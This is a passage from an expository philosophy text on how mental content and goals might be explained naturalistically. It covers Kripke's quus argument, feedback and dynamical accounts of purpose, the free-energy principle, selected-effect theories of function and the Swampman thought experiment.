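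Block therefore added a second factor that connects thoughts to things outside the head. Gilbert Harman instead extended the role to include perception, action and the environment. Morgan and Piccinini complain that defenders of such "long-armed" roles have done little to explain the relation to the environment. If that relation is just covariation, the disjunction and distality problems return.

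A theorist must also decide how much of a thought's causal role determines its content. A vet and a child draw different conclusions from the thought that an animal is a dog. If every inference contributes to the content, the vet and the child never have the same thought and cannot disagree about whether dogs bite. A theorist who counts only some inferences needs a way to choose them.

Mistakes are even harder to accommodate. Suppose a woman tends to forget to carry when she adds, so she writes 115 for 68 + 57 instead of 125. Her disposition to write 115 is as real as her disposition to write 5 for 2 + 3. If all her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", then she means a function that gives 115 for these numbers, and her answer is correct. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to a person's answers instead of a state's causes.

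### Kripke's argument about "plus" and "quus"

In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Saul Kripke showed that the problem arises even for someone who has never made a slip. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5.

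Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quus. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past meaning is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer instead.

She might say that she learned a rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But she has also used "count" in only a finite number of cases, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. The sceptic can also reinterpret any further instructions she gave herself.

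Dispositions look like a better answer, though Kripke raises three objections to it. Even before anyone asked, she was disposed to say 125 and not 5, which does seem to count against quus. The first objection is that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. A function that matches addition up to that point and then differs fits her dispositions just as well. Second, she may also be disposed to make mistakes, like the woman who forgets to carry. Third, a disposition is a fact about what she would say, whereas meaning addition determines what she ought to say, so being disposed to answer 5 wouldn't by itself have made 5 correct.

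A dispositionalist can soften the last objection by treating correctness as a descriptive norm, but must still explain what makes some answers right and others wrong. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what the speaker meant, a conclusion most philosophers have tried to avoid.

### What the dispositionalist replies presuppose

One reply is to idealise and say that she means the function she would compute if she had unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do; she might go mad. If we stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, we assume what we were trying to explain. Fodor answered that scientists idealise all the time. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space, and physicists can use it without knowing what a real gas of such molecules would be like.

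The comparison helps with very long numbers. But physicists have a theory of gases that explains why the size of molecules makes real gases depart from the law. To treat the forgotten 1 the same way, we would need a theory of the woman's mind on which forgetting is interference and carrying is part of the underlying process, without assuming that she means addition.

Jared Warren has proposed a way to explain how a person can be disposed to add very long numbers without imagining that she has a larger brain. She has simple dispositions to add two digits, carry, and move one column to the left, and by repeating these steps she could add numbers of any length. This answers the objection that her dispositions are finite, provided that a chain of steps counts as something she is disposed to do even if she would die before finishing it. But if one of her simple dispositions is to forget to carry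 the 1, repeating it produces a function other than addition.

Other dispositionalists count only the answers she would give in normal conditions, when she is rested, sober and equipped with pencil and paper. This excludes many slips, but not a bad habit that persists even in the best conditions. As with the frog, defining normal conditions as those in which she gets things right would be circular. Paul Boghossian argued that belief poses a deeper obstacle. Whether someone forms a belief always depends on what else she believes, so normal conditions would have to exclude misleading background beliefs, and a theorist could not list those without mentioning their contents.

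"Normal" might instead mean that her brain is working as it should. Kripke considered a similar suggestion about machines. If a calculator with a worn part displays 115 for 68 + 57, we say it has broken down, because we know what its designer intended. Without that knowledge, we could just as well describe it as a working machine that computes a different function. Nobody designed the woman's brain, so a dispositionalist who says it is malfunctioning needs some other source for the standard of how it should work.

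## Building goal-directedness from dynamics

A salmon that meets a weir and tries another channel corrects its own course, and the correction does not depend on a designer or an observer. The missing standard may therefore lie in how a system behaves over time. If a system keeps heading for the same outcome whatever knocks it off course, that outcome could be its goal, and falling short could count as failure. Engineers, biologists and philosophers pursued this idea in the mid-twentieth century. It seemed to offer a way to explain purpose without mentioning minds or supposing that future events cause present ones.

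### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

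Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's short essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which a thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A homing torpedo has a goal in this sense because it steers towards its target. A clock has no such goal, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands do not move towards any final condition.

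In negative feedback, the gap between the system's present state and the goal controls what the system does next. If the torpedo points to the left of a ship, signals from the ship make it turn right, and the turn gets smaller as the gap closes. These corrections can overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light, where each overshoot produces a stronger signal and a bigger swing back, until the machine misses the light altogether. They noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

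Here the theory does allow for failure, since a fault in the feedback explains why the glass misses the mouth. But it assumes that the mouth was the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues measure error from the final state "interpreted as the purpose", and they don't say who interprets it. If interpretation requires a mind, the account fails the test of independence.

A feedback account of goal-directedness also excludes some behaviour that seems to have an aim. A frog that misses a fly seems to have failed at something, but its strike is so fast that signals from the eye probably can't alter it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback, so they call the strike purposeful but not teleological.

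### Nagel's conditions and a cup of coffee

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a more general description of the behaviour itself. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out the three conditions that Nagel arrived at:

- The system can reach the goal state from different starting points or by different paths (plasticity).
- Within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal state (persistence).
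- The variables that control its behaviour are independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others (independence).

Nagel's main example was the water in a mammal's blood. If its concentration rises above about 90%, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. If it falls, the reverse happens.

The third condition is meant to exclude cases like this one. Suppose a room loses heat to the cold air outside at a steady 1 degree a minute. A heater adds 1 degree a minute when the thermometer reads 20, less when the room is warmer, and more when it is colder. Another room in the house stays at 20 degrees, and a cup of coffee stands in it.

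| Temperature (T) | Heater adds, per minute | Room loses, per minute | Net change in heated room | Net change in coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

With time in minutes, both the heated room and the coffee obey the equation

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 20).

If the room or the coffee starts at 30 degrees, its temperature after t minutes is 20 + 10e^(−0.1t), or about 23.7 degrees after ten minutes. Both approach 20 degrees whether they start above or below it, so both are plastic. Both also return towards 20 if someone briefly opens a window or pours cold milk into the cup, so both are persistent. But hardly anyone would say that the coffee is trying to reach 20 degrees.

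Nagel's condition of independence seems to separate the thermostat from the cooling coffee. If the wire between the thermometer and the heater is cut, any output from the heater is compatible with any temperature in the room. The two go together only because someone connected them. Nagel made the same point about the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If an engineer unhitches the governor, no law of nature connects the spread of the arms with the speed of the engine. The coffee has no such connection to cut, because physical law determines how fast it cools at each temperature.

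Bedau replies that other systems that merely settle into equilibrium can also pass this test. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when pushed, but not if the bowl is shattered, so its return depends on how the system is put together as well as on gravity. Likewise, pouring the coffee into a vacuum flask largely stops its rate of cooling from depending on the room's temperature.

He tries several other readings of the condition. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. If the disturbances and the corrections must be independent of each other, the blood no longer qualifies, because a healthy body matches the corrections to the disturbances. Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help either. A pendulum would still have no goal if it hung from a rubber band and the temperature around it depended on the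 number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau argues that a return to equilibrium must be good for something or someone to count as goal-directed. He imagines an animal with a marble and bowl as an organ of balance. The marble moves as it did before, but now it contributes to a goal because the animal benefits from balance. Similarly, the heater benefits the people in the house. Water benefits a plant, which has interests. A vortex in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests. Bedau concedes that this view may mean giving up a purely descriptive account. Anyone who wants to keep one must explain why a plant has interests and a vortex doesn't.

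### When the goal is never reached or does not exist

On a colder night, the heated room loses 1.5 degrees a minute instead of 1. The heater now balances the loss only at 15 degrees, and the equation becomes

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 15).

The householder set the dial to 20 degrees and will say that the heater isn't keeping up. But the system now moves toward 15 from any nearby starting point and returns there after a disturbance. If its goal is whatever state it settles into, then its goal is 15 degrees and it hasn't failed to reach it.

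A state that a system settles into over time is called an attractor. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that if goals were simply attractors, no end state could ever be a failure. The main goal of every living thing would then be to die. Bedau raises the related problem that this view would assign the wrong goal to a defective system. In the heated room, the number on the dial provides a standard for success and failure, but only because a person chose it.

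Sometimes the thing an animal is seeking doesn't exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The stream sends no signals, so feedback from it can't be directing the fish. A defender of the feedback account might say that the salmon would have reached the stream if it were still there. But the same salmon might also have swum into a tank that smelled like the stream, and its actual behaviour doesn't show which of these hypothetical endings was the goal.

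Yin's later defence of feedback, *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On this view, the salmon could be trying to bring about a certain smell, a goal it can have even if the stream doesn't exist. But this solution to the problem of absence brings back the distality problem, because the salmon's goal then seems to be the smell and not the place, just as the frog's cell seemed to represent a pattern on the retina and not a fly.

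A dynamic system can keep working towards an outcome that hasn't occurred. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) describes a simulated robot that collects paint from buckets and applies it to blocks. Its intentions are peaks of activity in a model of groups of nerve cells. Activity normally falls back to a resting level, but once an input pushes it past a threshold, neighbouring cells excite one another and sustain the peak. Each intention comes with a prediction of what the robot will perceive if it succeeds. One node in the network switches the intention off when perception matches the prediction, and another switches it off when the attempt fails. For example, if the robot tries to recall where it saw a bucket of a certain colour and no memory fits, the second node stops the attempt and the robot starts exploring.

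This shows how an intention can last, guide movement and end in success or failure without input from its object. But the dynamics don't explain why a peak represents blue paint rather than red. Tekülve and Schöner say that connections to the sensors and motors determine what the activity in each part of the network represents. The content of the robot's goals therefore depends on covariation and causal role, so this explanation has the same problems as accounts based on those.

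Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have something in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. If they have nothing in common, we may be projecting goals onto processes that merely remind us of our own purposes. Either result is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain representation in terms of goals, because goals would depend on representation in the first case and on us in the second.

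### Bennett's case against the thermostat

Even a perfect description of a thermostat's behaviour might give us no reason to mention a goal. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers a thermostat whose switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This statement about the switch covers exactly the same behaviour as the statement that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68, and a single mechanism explains that behaviour. Bennett thinks the goal description is then false, not just unnecessary.

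He argues that a system really has beliefs and desires only if some range of its behaviour falls under one account of what it wants and thinks, but under no single mechanical generalisation. An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, and it responds to many kinds of sight, sound and smell. In each case, it has evidence that something it could do would lead to food. Describing its goal groups together facts that physiology would treat separately. It also lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, even when we have no idea which muscles it will use.

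Some apparently clever behaviour fails this test. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. They appear to plan the route in advance, but experiments showed that at each moment they follow a simple rule based on whether they can see horizontal lines. Bennett thinks most people would stop attributing wants and thoughts to an animal once they learned of such a mechanism. His example is a chameleon whose tongue shoots out through a simple causal link with the fly's position.

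The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still have intentions. Bennett replies that this depends on what triggers the movement. If many different cues can lead to the same movement, the animal may qualify, but if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, it doesn't. By this standard, the frog's snap is no evidence that it wants flies. The standard depends on how many mechanisms there are, not on how many we know about, so our ignorance of a frog's mechanisms is no reason to credit it with desires.

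The condition is a matter of degree. A house that keeps warm with a heater, blinds, fans and a stove, each with its own kind of sensor, would meet it better than a thermostat does, but the owner would still choose the temperature. So Bennett's condition helps to show when it is useful to talk of goals, but not where the goals come from. He intended it as a test of when to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, not as a way to do without mental terms, since it mentions thoughts and evidence.

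### Living systems as their own standard

Many biologists and philosophers think a system can have interests that nobody gave it if its continued existence depends on what it does. A cell, for example, falls apart if it stops taking in food, while a heater can stay intact for years without warming the house.

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, and the membrane keeps together the molecules that carry out the reactions. This circular process gives the cell a norm, because some changes let the process continue and others stop it. Varela later used this norm to explain meaning. On his account, sugar counts as food only for a creature that needs it.

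But self-production alone allows only one failure, the end of the system. A starving bacterium and a well-fed one are both still producing themselves. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that explaining how things can go better or worse for a living creature requires a further capacity, adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that take it towards the limits of survival from changes that take it away from them, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. A bacterium does this when it swims towards more sugar as its reserves fall. If its receptors fail and it stays where it is, it has gone wrong while still alive. Adaptivity therefore gives the bacterium goals, such as finding sugar, but they are goals only because they help it persist.

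Matteo Mossio and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the parts of organisms in 2009. On their organisational account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the system and the system in turn maintains it. The heart pumps blood to the lungs and liver, which help to keep the heart alive. It also makes a thumping noise, but this is not a function because the noise doesn't help to maintain the body. Organisational functions depend on how the body works now, unlike selected-effect functions, which depend on what past hearts did. A candle flame also helps to maintain itself, by melting and drawing up the wax that feeds it, but Mossio and colleagues do not attribute functions to it because it lacks different parts that make different contributions.

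The organisational account has to explain malfunction. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing, so on a strict reading it has lost its function and cannot be failing to perform it. Barandiaran and Rama draw on the idea that the other organs can carry on only if the heart pumps at a suitable rate. A heart that beats too slowly therefore fails by a standard set by the rest of the body. The suitable rate varies with circumstances, just as someone who has held their breath needs to breathe faster afterwards.

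This explains why slow pumping is bad for the body, but some goals don't serve the organism's own survival. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upstream, spawns and dies. If its goals all served its own continued existence, the journey would be a malfunction. Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno later replied that a self-maintaining organisation can extend over more than one generation. Reproduction can then count as a goal, but the lineage is what persists, so it is less clear why the goal belongs to the individual salmon.

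### Habits and goals in behaviour

Barandiaran and Rama look for a kind of self-maintenance in behaviour itself. A habit strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that make it likely to recur. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a web of habits that support one another can amount to an identity. An action goes well or badly depending on how it affects this web.

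Within the web, goals are temporary attractors. Barandiaran and Rama compare behaviour to a ball rolling over an elastic blanket, which changes shape as the ball moves. Thirst creates a slope that leads to a drink. Once the person has drunk, that slope flattens and other slopes guide behaviour. Goals also form levels. For example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She looks in the fridge and the pantry, tries a shop, and then finds the drink in a café. If she hadn't found any, she might have looked for another way to enjoy the evening.

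On this account, a process is teleological only if it passes through three stages. The goal must shape the start of the action. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or find another route. Afterwards, success must lead to something else, and failure to a changed attempt or to giving up in a way that makes sense given the agent's other goals. A washing machine that repeats the same cycle forever doesn't meet the last requirement, and neither does a soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun.

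Barandiaran and Rama's main example of failure is an experiment with infants between 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A. They follow a dynamic explanation by the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, in which the memory of earlier movements pulls the infant towards A while a weaker memory of the toy pulls towards B. The mistake is a lack of coordination between these tendencies, such as looking towards B while crawling towards A.

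This explains the mistake only if the infant was trying to get the toy. If the goal was to repeat a habit, going to A was a success. There is some evidence that infants are trying to get the toy. In one experiment, they changed direction when the object they were reaching for moved, and in another they looked at the adults more after searching in the wrong place. But the most relevant observation would be what an infant does after searching at A. Barandiaran and Rama were surprised to find that little has been published about this. They report only that experimenters told them infants sometimes go straight on to B.

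The habit-based account allows for goals other than bodily survival, since a web of habits can include smoking and can maintain itself while the smoker's health declines. It has more trouble explaining how someone could want to leave their whole way of life behind, because that person's goal would be to end the organisation that is supposed to be the source of all their goals.

Barandiaran and Rama also discuss unreachable goals. A musician may keep practising for a concert in a famous hall that has been demolished. They say the hall can still act as an attractor in the musician's behaviour. But no path now leads to the hall, so whatever organises the practice must be in the musician or the remaining surroundings. The account doesn't yet explain what makes this a goal about that particular hall rather than about fame or halls of that kind.

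The account also risks circularity. Barandiaran and Rama say that an action must involve some understanding that it has succeeded, and that giving up leaves a trace of frustration, regret or relief. These are themselves mental states. Barandiaran and Rama might be able to redescribe them as changes in the landscape of attractors, but they would then have to show that a simple physical system could not undergo the same changes.

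### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to capture self-maintenance in a single mathematical principle. He argues that anything that lasts must stay within a small part of the range of states it could be in. For example, a fish has to stay in water. Friston measures how unusual a state is by its surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability of finding that kind of system in that state. A state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. In these terms, a system that lasts keeps its average surprise low.

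An organism has no direct access to this quantity, because its sensory signals could have many causes. According to the free-energy principle, it behaves as if it were minimising a different quantity that is never smaller than the surprise of its signals:

free energy = surprise + divergence.

The divergence measures how much the organism's implicit estimate of what causes its signals differs from the best possible estimate. The organism can reduce free energy by improving its estimate or by acting so that it gets the signals it expects. The first resembles correcting a belief, and the second resembles fulfilling a desire.

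On this account, the norm comes from the states typical of that kind of system. An organism can fail by ending up in an atypical state or by estimating its surroundings poorly. But what is typical need not be good or correct, as the frog's pellets showed. The states of someone with a lifelong illness, for example, may be entirely predictable.

The principle can describe goals other than survival, because a modeller can give any outcome a high probability and the modelled agent will act to bring it about. Suzy's trip to Graceland would fit a model in which she strongly expects to meet Elvis. But she has never met him, so the high probability cannot come from how often she has done so. The modeller would have to set it high because she wants to meet him, which leaves the desire unexplained.

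A common complaint is that the formalism applies to far too much. The cup of coffee shows why. Suppose that small random fluctuations keep its temperature moving slightly, and that over a long period the readings form a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of σ. Then:

1. The surprise of a temperature T is (T − 20)²/2σ², plus a constant.
2. The slope of the surprise at T is (T − 20)/σ².
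3. The cooling equation can therefore be written as dT/dt = −0.1σ² × (slope of the surprise).

Apart from the fluctuations, the coffee always moves towards less surprising temperatures. The full principle also requires a boundary, known as a Markov blanket, through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. But this requirement may not exclude much. In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that Markov blankets are primarily features of statistical models, and that treating them as the real edges of organisms takes assumptions beyond the mathematics.

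Friston and his supporters reply that a principle of this kind can have wide scope without being defective, just as the principle of least action covers both planets and pendulums. On their view, the free energy principle describes what all lasting systems have in common, and more specific models have to account for the differences between them. Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues proposed one such difference in 2018. When two pendulum clocks on the same beam gradually fall into step, the mathematics describes each as if it were predicting the other. An organism, unlike the clocks, has a model of what would happen if it acted in various ways, which lets it choose between actions.

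The reply answers the charge of triviality, but it explains goals by the model rather than by the principle. The coffee has no goal because nothing in it represents the temperature it might have in ten minutes. An organism with such a model has states that represent outcomes that may never occur, and neither minimising free energy nor staying alive explains how those states represent them.

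## Choosing a notion of function that allows for malfunction

Nobody designed a frog's visual system, a rat's map of an arena or a woman's way of adding, but each can go wrong only if there is something it is supposed to do. Biologists apply this kind of standard to organs when they say that a heart is for pumping blood and that a heart that can't pump is defective. Philosophers who explain content by function want to apply the same standard to mental states.

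The standard helps only if an item can have a function that it fails to perform. Suppose the frog's detector cell has the function of firing when there is a fly. If a pellet sets it off, a theorist has a basis for calling the firing a mistake. But if a cell's function is whatever the cell does, then this cell's function is to fire at flies and pellets, and the disjunction problem returns.

Something can fail to perform its function because of its circumstances or because it is damaged. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, although fertilising eggs is what sperm are for. Most are healthy and just unlucky. A damaged item would fail even in good circumstances. A theory of content must allow for these two kinds of failure, because people make mistakes both in fog and after strokes.

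### A heart that cannot pump

A man's heart is so damaged that it no longer contracts, and a machine circulates his blood. His doctors say his heart has failed. Theories of function disagree about whether it still has the function of pumping.

| Theory of function | Why hearts have the function of pumping | Does this heart have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Their pumping helps to explain what the body can do | No |
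| Present fitness | They are disposed to pump, which helps their owners to survive and reproduce | No |
| Statistical normality | Pumping is what hearts of the species typically contribute | Yes, while most hearts pump |
| Selected effects | Earlier hearts pumped, and that is why there are hearts now | Yes |

Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role theory of function in 1975. As Graham (2014) explains in *The Function of Perception*, Cummins compared organisms to an assembly line. To explain how a factory makes cars, an engineer divides the work into tasks, and the function of each station is the task it carries out. A physiologist does the same with the digestive system, then with the mouth, then with the tongue. Such an analysis explains how a system works without explaining why its parts exist. Cummins thought that earlier philosophers had assumed that stating a thing's function explains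 why it is there.

The damaged heart doesn't pump, so on the causal-role theory it doesn't have the function of pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of the theory accept this and argue that biology can do without the notion of malfunction. A surgeon might accept it too, since she can still say that the heart no longer does what the patient needs. This is a much bigger problem for a theorist of content, because if "mistake" meant only that a brain state doesn't do what someone needs, the standard would depend on which needs an observer chose to consider.

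John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter based function instead on an item's disposition to help its owner survive and reproduce. Their theory allows for failures caused by unfavorable circumstances. A drowning man's lungs have the function of supplying oxygen because they would still do so in air. The damaged heart, however, has lost the disposition as well as the activity. A defender could appeal to what hearts in general are disposed to do, but would then have to explain what makes this one a heart, since it doesn't pump. If the answer is that its owner inherited it from a line of ancestors with hearts, the theory relies on the past after all.

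For Christopher Boorse, an organ malfunctions when it contributes less than is typical for its species. By that standard the damaged heart is defective, because most hearts pump. But if an epidemic left most people with hearts like this one, their condition would be typical and no longer a malfunction. One could avoid this by averaging over several centuries, though that again makes the heart's function depend on what earlier hearts did. (The organisational account of Mossio and colleagues takes its standard from what the rest of the living body demands.)

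A selected-effect function is the effect for which past items of a type were selected, so a damaged item keeps its function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* emphasizes that items sometimes cannot do what they are for. The theory also allows for functions that items rarely perform. Papineau imagines that vervet monkeys give most of their eagle alarms at clouds and aeroplanes. The habit is still useful, because a false alarm only makes the monkeys glance upwards, while missing an eagle can be fatal. The calls would still have the function of warning about eagles, because only the warnings about real eagles helped the monkeys.

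### Wright's formula and the electrified pole

The thesis that functions are selected effects goes back at least to the French philosopher Edmond Goblot, who defended it in three papers at the start of the twentieth century, as Garson (2020) shows in *Edmond Goblot's Selected Effects Theory of Function*. Larry Wright made it widely known. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) describes much of the work that followed Wright's 1973 article as refining his idea, including some by philosophers who would not have described it that way.

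In 1976 Wright gave this formula. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Pumping is a consequence of having a heart, and we have hearts because they pump.

The second condition seems to let an effect explain its own cause, but the effect that explains a trait comes from earlier instances of that trait. Garson discusses zebras, which according to the leading theory have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The stripes of earlier zebras kept flies away, so those zebras left more offspring, which inherited the stripes.

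Wright wanted the formula to cover artefacts too, and to be acceptable even to a biologist who believed in creation, so he left natural selection out of it. As a result, the formula covers too much. For example, a man grabs a pole that turns out to be electrified, and he can't let go because the current clenches his muscles. The current flows through him because he is gripping the pole, and he is still gripping it because his grip lets the current through. By the formula, the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added that the consequence must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it must be adaptive.

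A heart too damaged to pump is a second counterexample. Pumping is not a consequence of its being there, so it fails the first condition. The formula therefore doesn't give it the function of pumping, and can't count its failure to pump as a malfunction.

### Neander's definition

Most later versions drop the first condition and replace the loose "because" in the second with a process of selection. In Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), the function of an organism's part is, roughly, to do what earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused the genotype for that part to be selected. Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes, including through relatives.

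Applied to the patient, the definition works like this:

1. His ancestors' hearts pumped blood.
2. Pumping helped those ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. It thereby caused selection of the genotype that produces hearts.
4. His heart is an expression of that genotype, so its function is to pump.

None of the steps requires that his own heart ever pumped. The man at the pole is no longer a problem either, because his grip isn't descended from earlier grips that spread because they conducted electricity.

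William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he can't have been referring to natural selection when he described the heart's function. Neander thought Harvey's ignorance of natural selection didn't matter, because she was analysing what biologists mean by "function" now. Ruth Millikan intended her definition to identify what functions are, whether or not people had this in mind when they used the word.

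### Flippers, emu wings and the charge of circularity

Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors because they were good for flying. But a penguin isn't defective for being unable to fly, so ancient selection alone doesn't determine a part's function. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that a part's function depends only on recent selection. A trait can be under recent selection even if every member of a species already has it, because selection can maintain the trait by removing harmful mutations as they arise.

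There may be periods in which no such mutations arise, leaving no variants to select among. It would be odd if hearts lost their function during such a period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that a trait keeps its function through such a gap if it remains useful. That seems sensible, but it makes present usefulness part of a theory that was meant to rest on history. The theory also remains vague about how recent the selection has to be.

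Another objection is that the theory is circular. What the damaged heart is for depends on what hearts were selected for. But if it counts as a heart only because it is for pumping, we must know its function before we can find it out. Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied in 2012 that we can find a part's function without already knowing what it is for, by starting with its ancestry. The mechanisms of inheritance connect the patient's heart to his parents' hearts, and theirs to a long line of earlier ones. We then divide the line wherever selection for some effect started or stopped. The patient's heart falls in a stretch with selection for pumping, while an emu's wing comes after selection for flight stopped.

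### Selection within a lifetime

No genes spread because they gave people a desire for a new iPhone, to use Papineau's example. For selected effects to explain the contents of learned states, selection must occur on a shorter timescale and must not depend on anyone's intentions.

Dretske found such a function in conditioning. Suppose a jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. An inner state that occurs when the jay sees black and orange wings now makes it turn away. Through learning, the state has come to control this movement because of what it indicated, and on Dretske's view this gives the state the function of indicating that.

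Justin Garson proposed in 2011 to broaden the idea of selection. Connections between nerve cells don't have offspring, but some persist while others disappear, and those that persist may do so because of their effects. If this counts as selection, a connection can acquire a function as the brain develops. But the broader idea may also assign functions to things that have none. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks that the function of hardness is to resist the waves. Garson later required the competing items to form a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, which pebbles on a beach generally don't.

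Millikan explains differently how new states can have functions. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The shade still has the function of matching the branch, because the mechanism that produced it was selected for matching the skin to whatever background the animal is on. Millikan calls this a derived function. A learning mechanism could give functions to its products in the same way. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that critics misunderstand this part of the theory when they think it cannot cover traits that first appear within an individual's lifetime.

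### A man made by lightning

If functions depend on history, something without a history has no functions. Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in his essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference.

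Davidson denied that Swampman has any thoughts. He argued that Swampman means nothing by the sound "house", because he never learned the word among houses. Davidson added that Swampman only needs time to build up a history of his own. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan recalls describing a similar accidental double in 1984 and denying it beliefs for a different reason, its lack of an evolutionary past. In her view, none of Swampman's organs are for forming beliefs, so there is no correct or incorrect way for him to use his brain.

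Many people find this incredible, but only some intuitions about Swampman are evidence against selected effects. The troublesome one is that some of his states are true or false, accurate or inaccurate, in the ordinary sense from the first moment. If he steps round a tree on his way out of the swamp, surely he has seen that there is a tree there, and would be wrong if he took a shadow for one. Other claims about him raise no difficulty. Every theory agrees that his brain chemistry is the same as Davidson's. He can also have "narrow content", if that just means whatever physical duplicates have in common. And nobody should say that he remembers Davidson's childhood, or that he is right to think he owns the house.

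*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a compromise in which a structure has content only if there is the right kind of reason for its *continued* presence. How the structure arose then matters less. If a connection in Swampman's brain persists because of what it does for him, it might soon qualify. He would then lack thoughts for only a short period, but the intuition that he has thoughts applies to that period too.

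### The duplicate car and the comparison with water

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition about Swampman by imagining that a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old car, a Tercel, except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the "tank". We want to say that the gauge is broken. Dretske answers that nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it can't be failing to do what it was designed for. If we can learn to give up the judgement that the gauge is broken, perhaps we can also give up the intuition about Swampman.

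The example is persuasive about function but less so about thought. A gauge has meaning only through the people who make and read it, so it is easy to agree that without them it has none. But people who credit Swampman with thoughts don't believe that his thoughts depend on a maker.

Millikan and Neander also argued that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is irrelevant. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water but have a different chemical make-up, XYZ. People who knew no chemistry would call it water, but they would be wrong, because water is H₂O. In the same way, Swampman could seem to have thoughts without having any. We would have to discover the nature of thought by studying actual thinkers, and on this view it turns out to depend on history.

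Papineau accepts the comparison with water but draws a different conclusion from it. He takes teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content at least partly from functions, to be a claim about what all actual representing creatures have in common, so an imaginary Swampman can't refute it. But a real Swampman would fit the pattern that makes us speak of representation at all, since his inner states would guide him to his ends. In that case, Papineau writes, "Teleosemantics would simply be false". Millikan would say that the same creature doesn't think. Papineau's defence, unlike hers, therefore makes the truth of the theory depend on there being no such accidental creatures.

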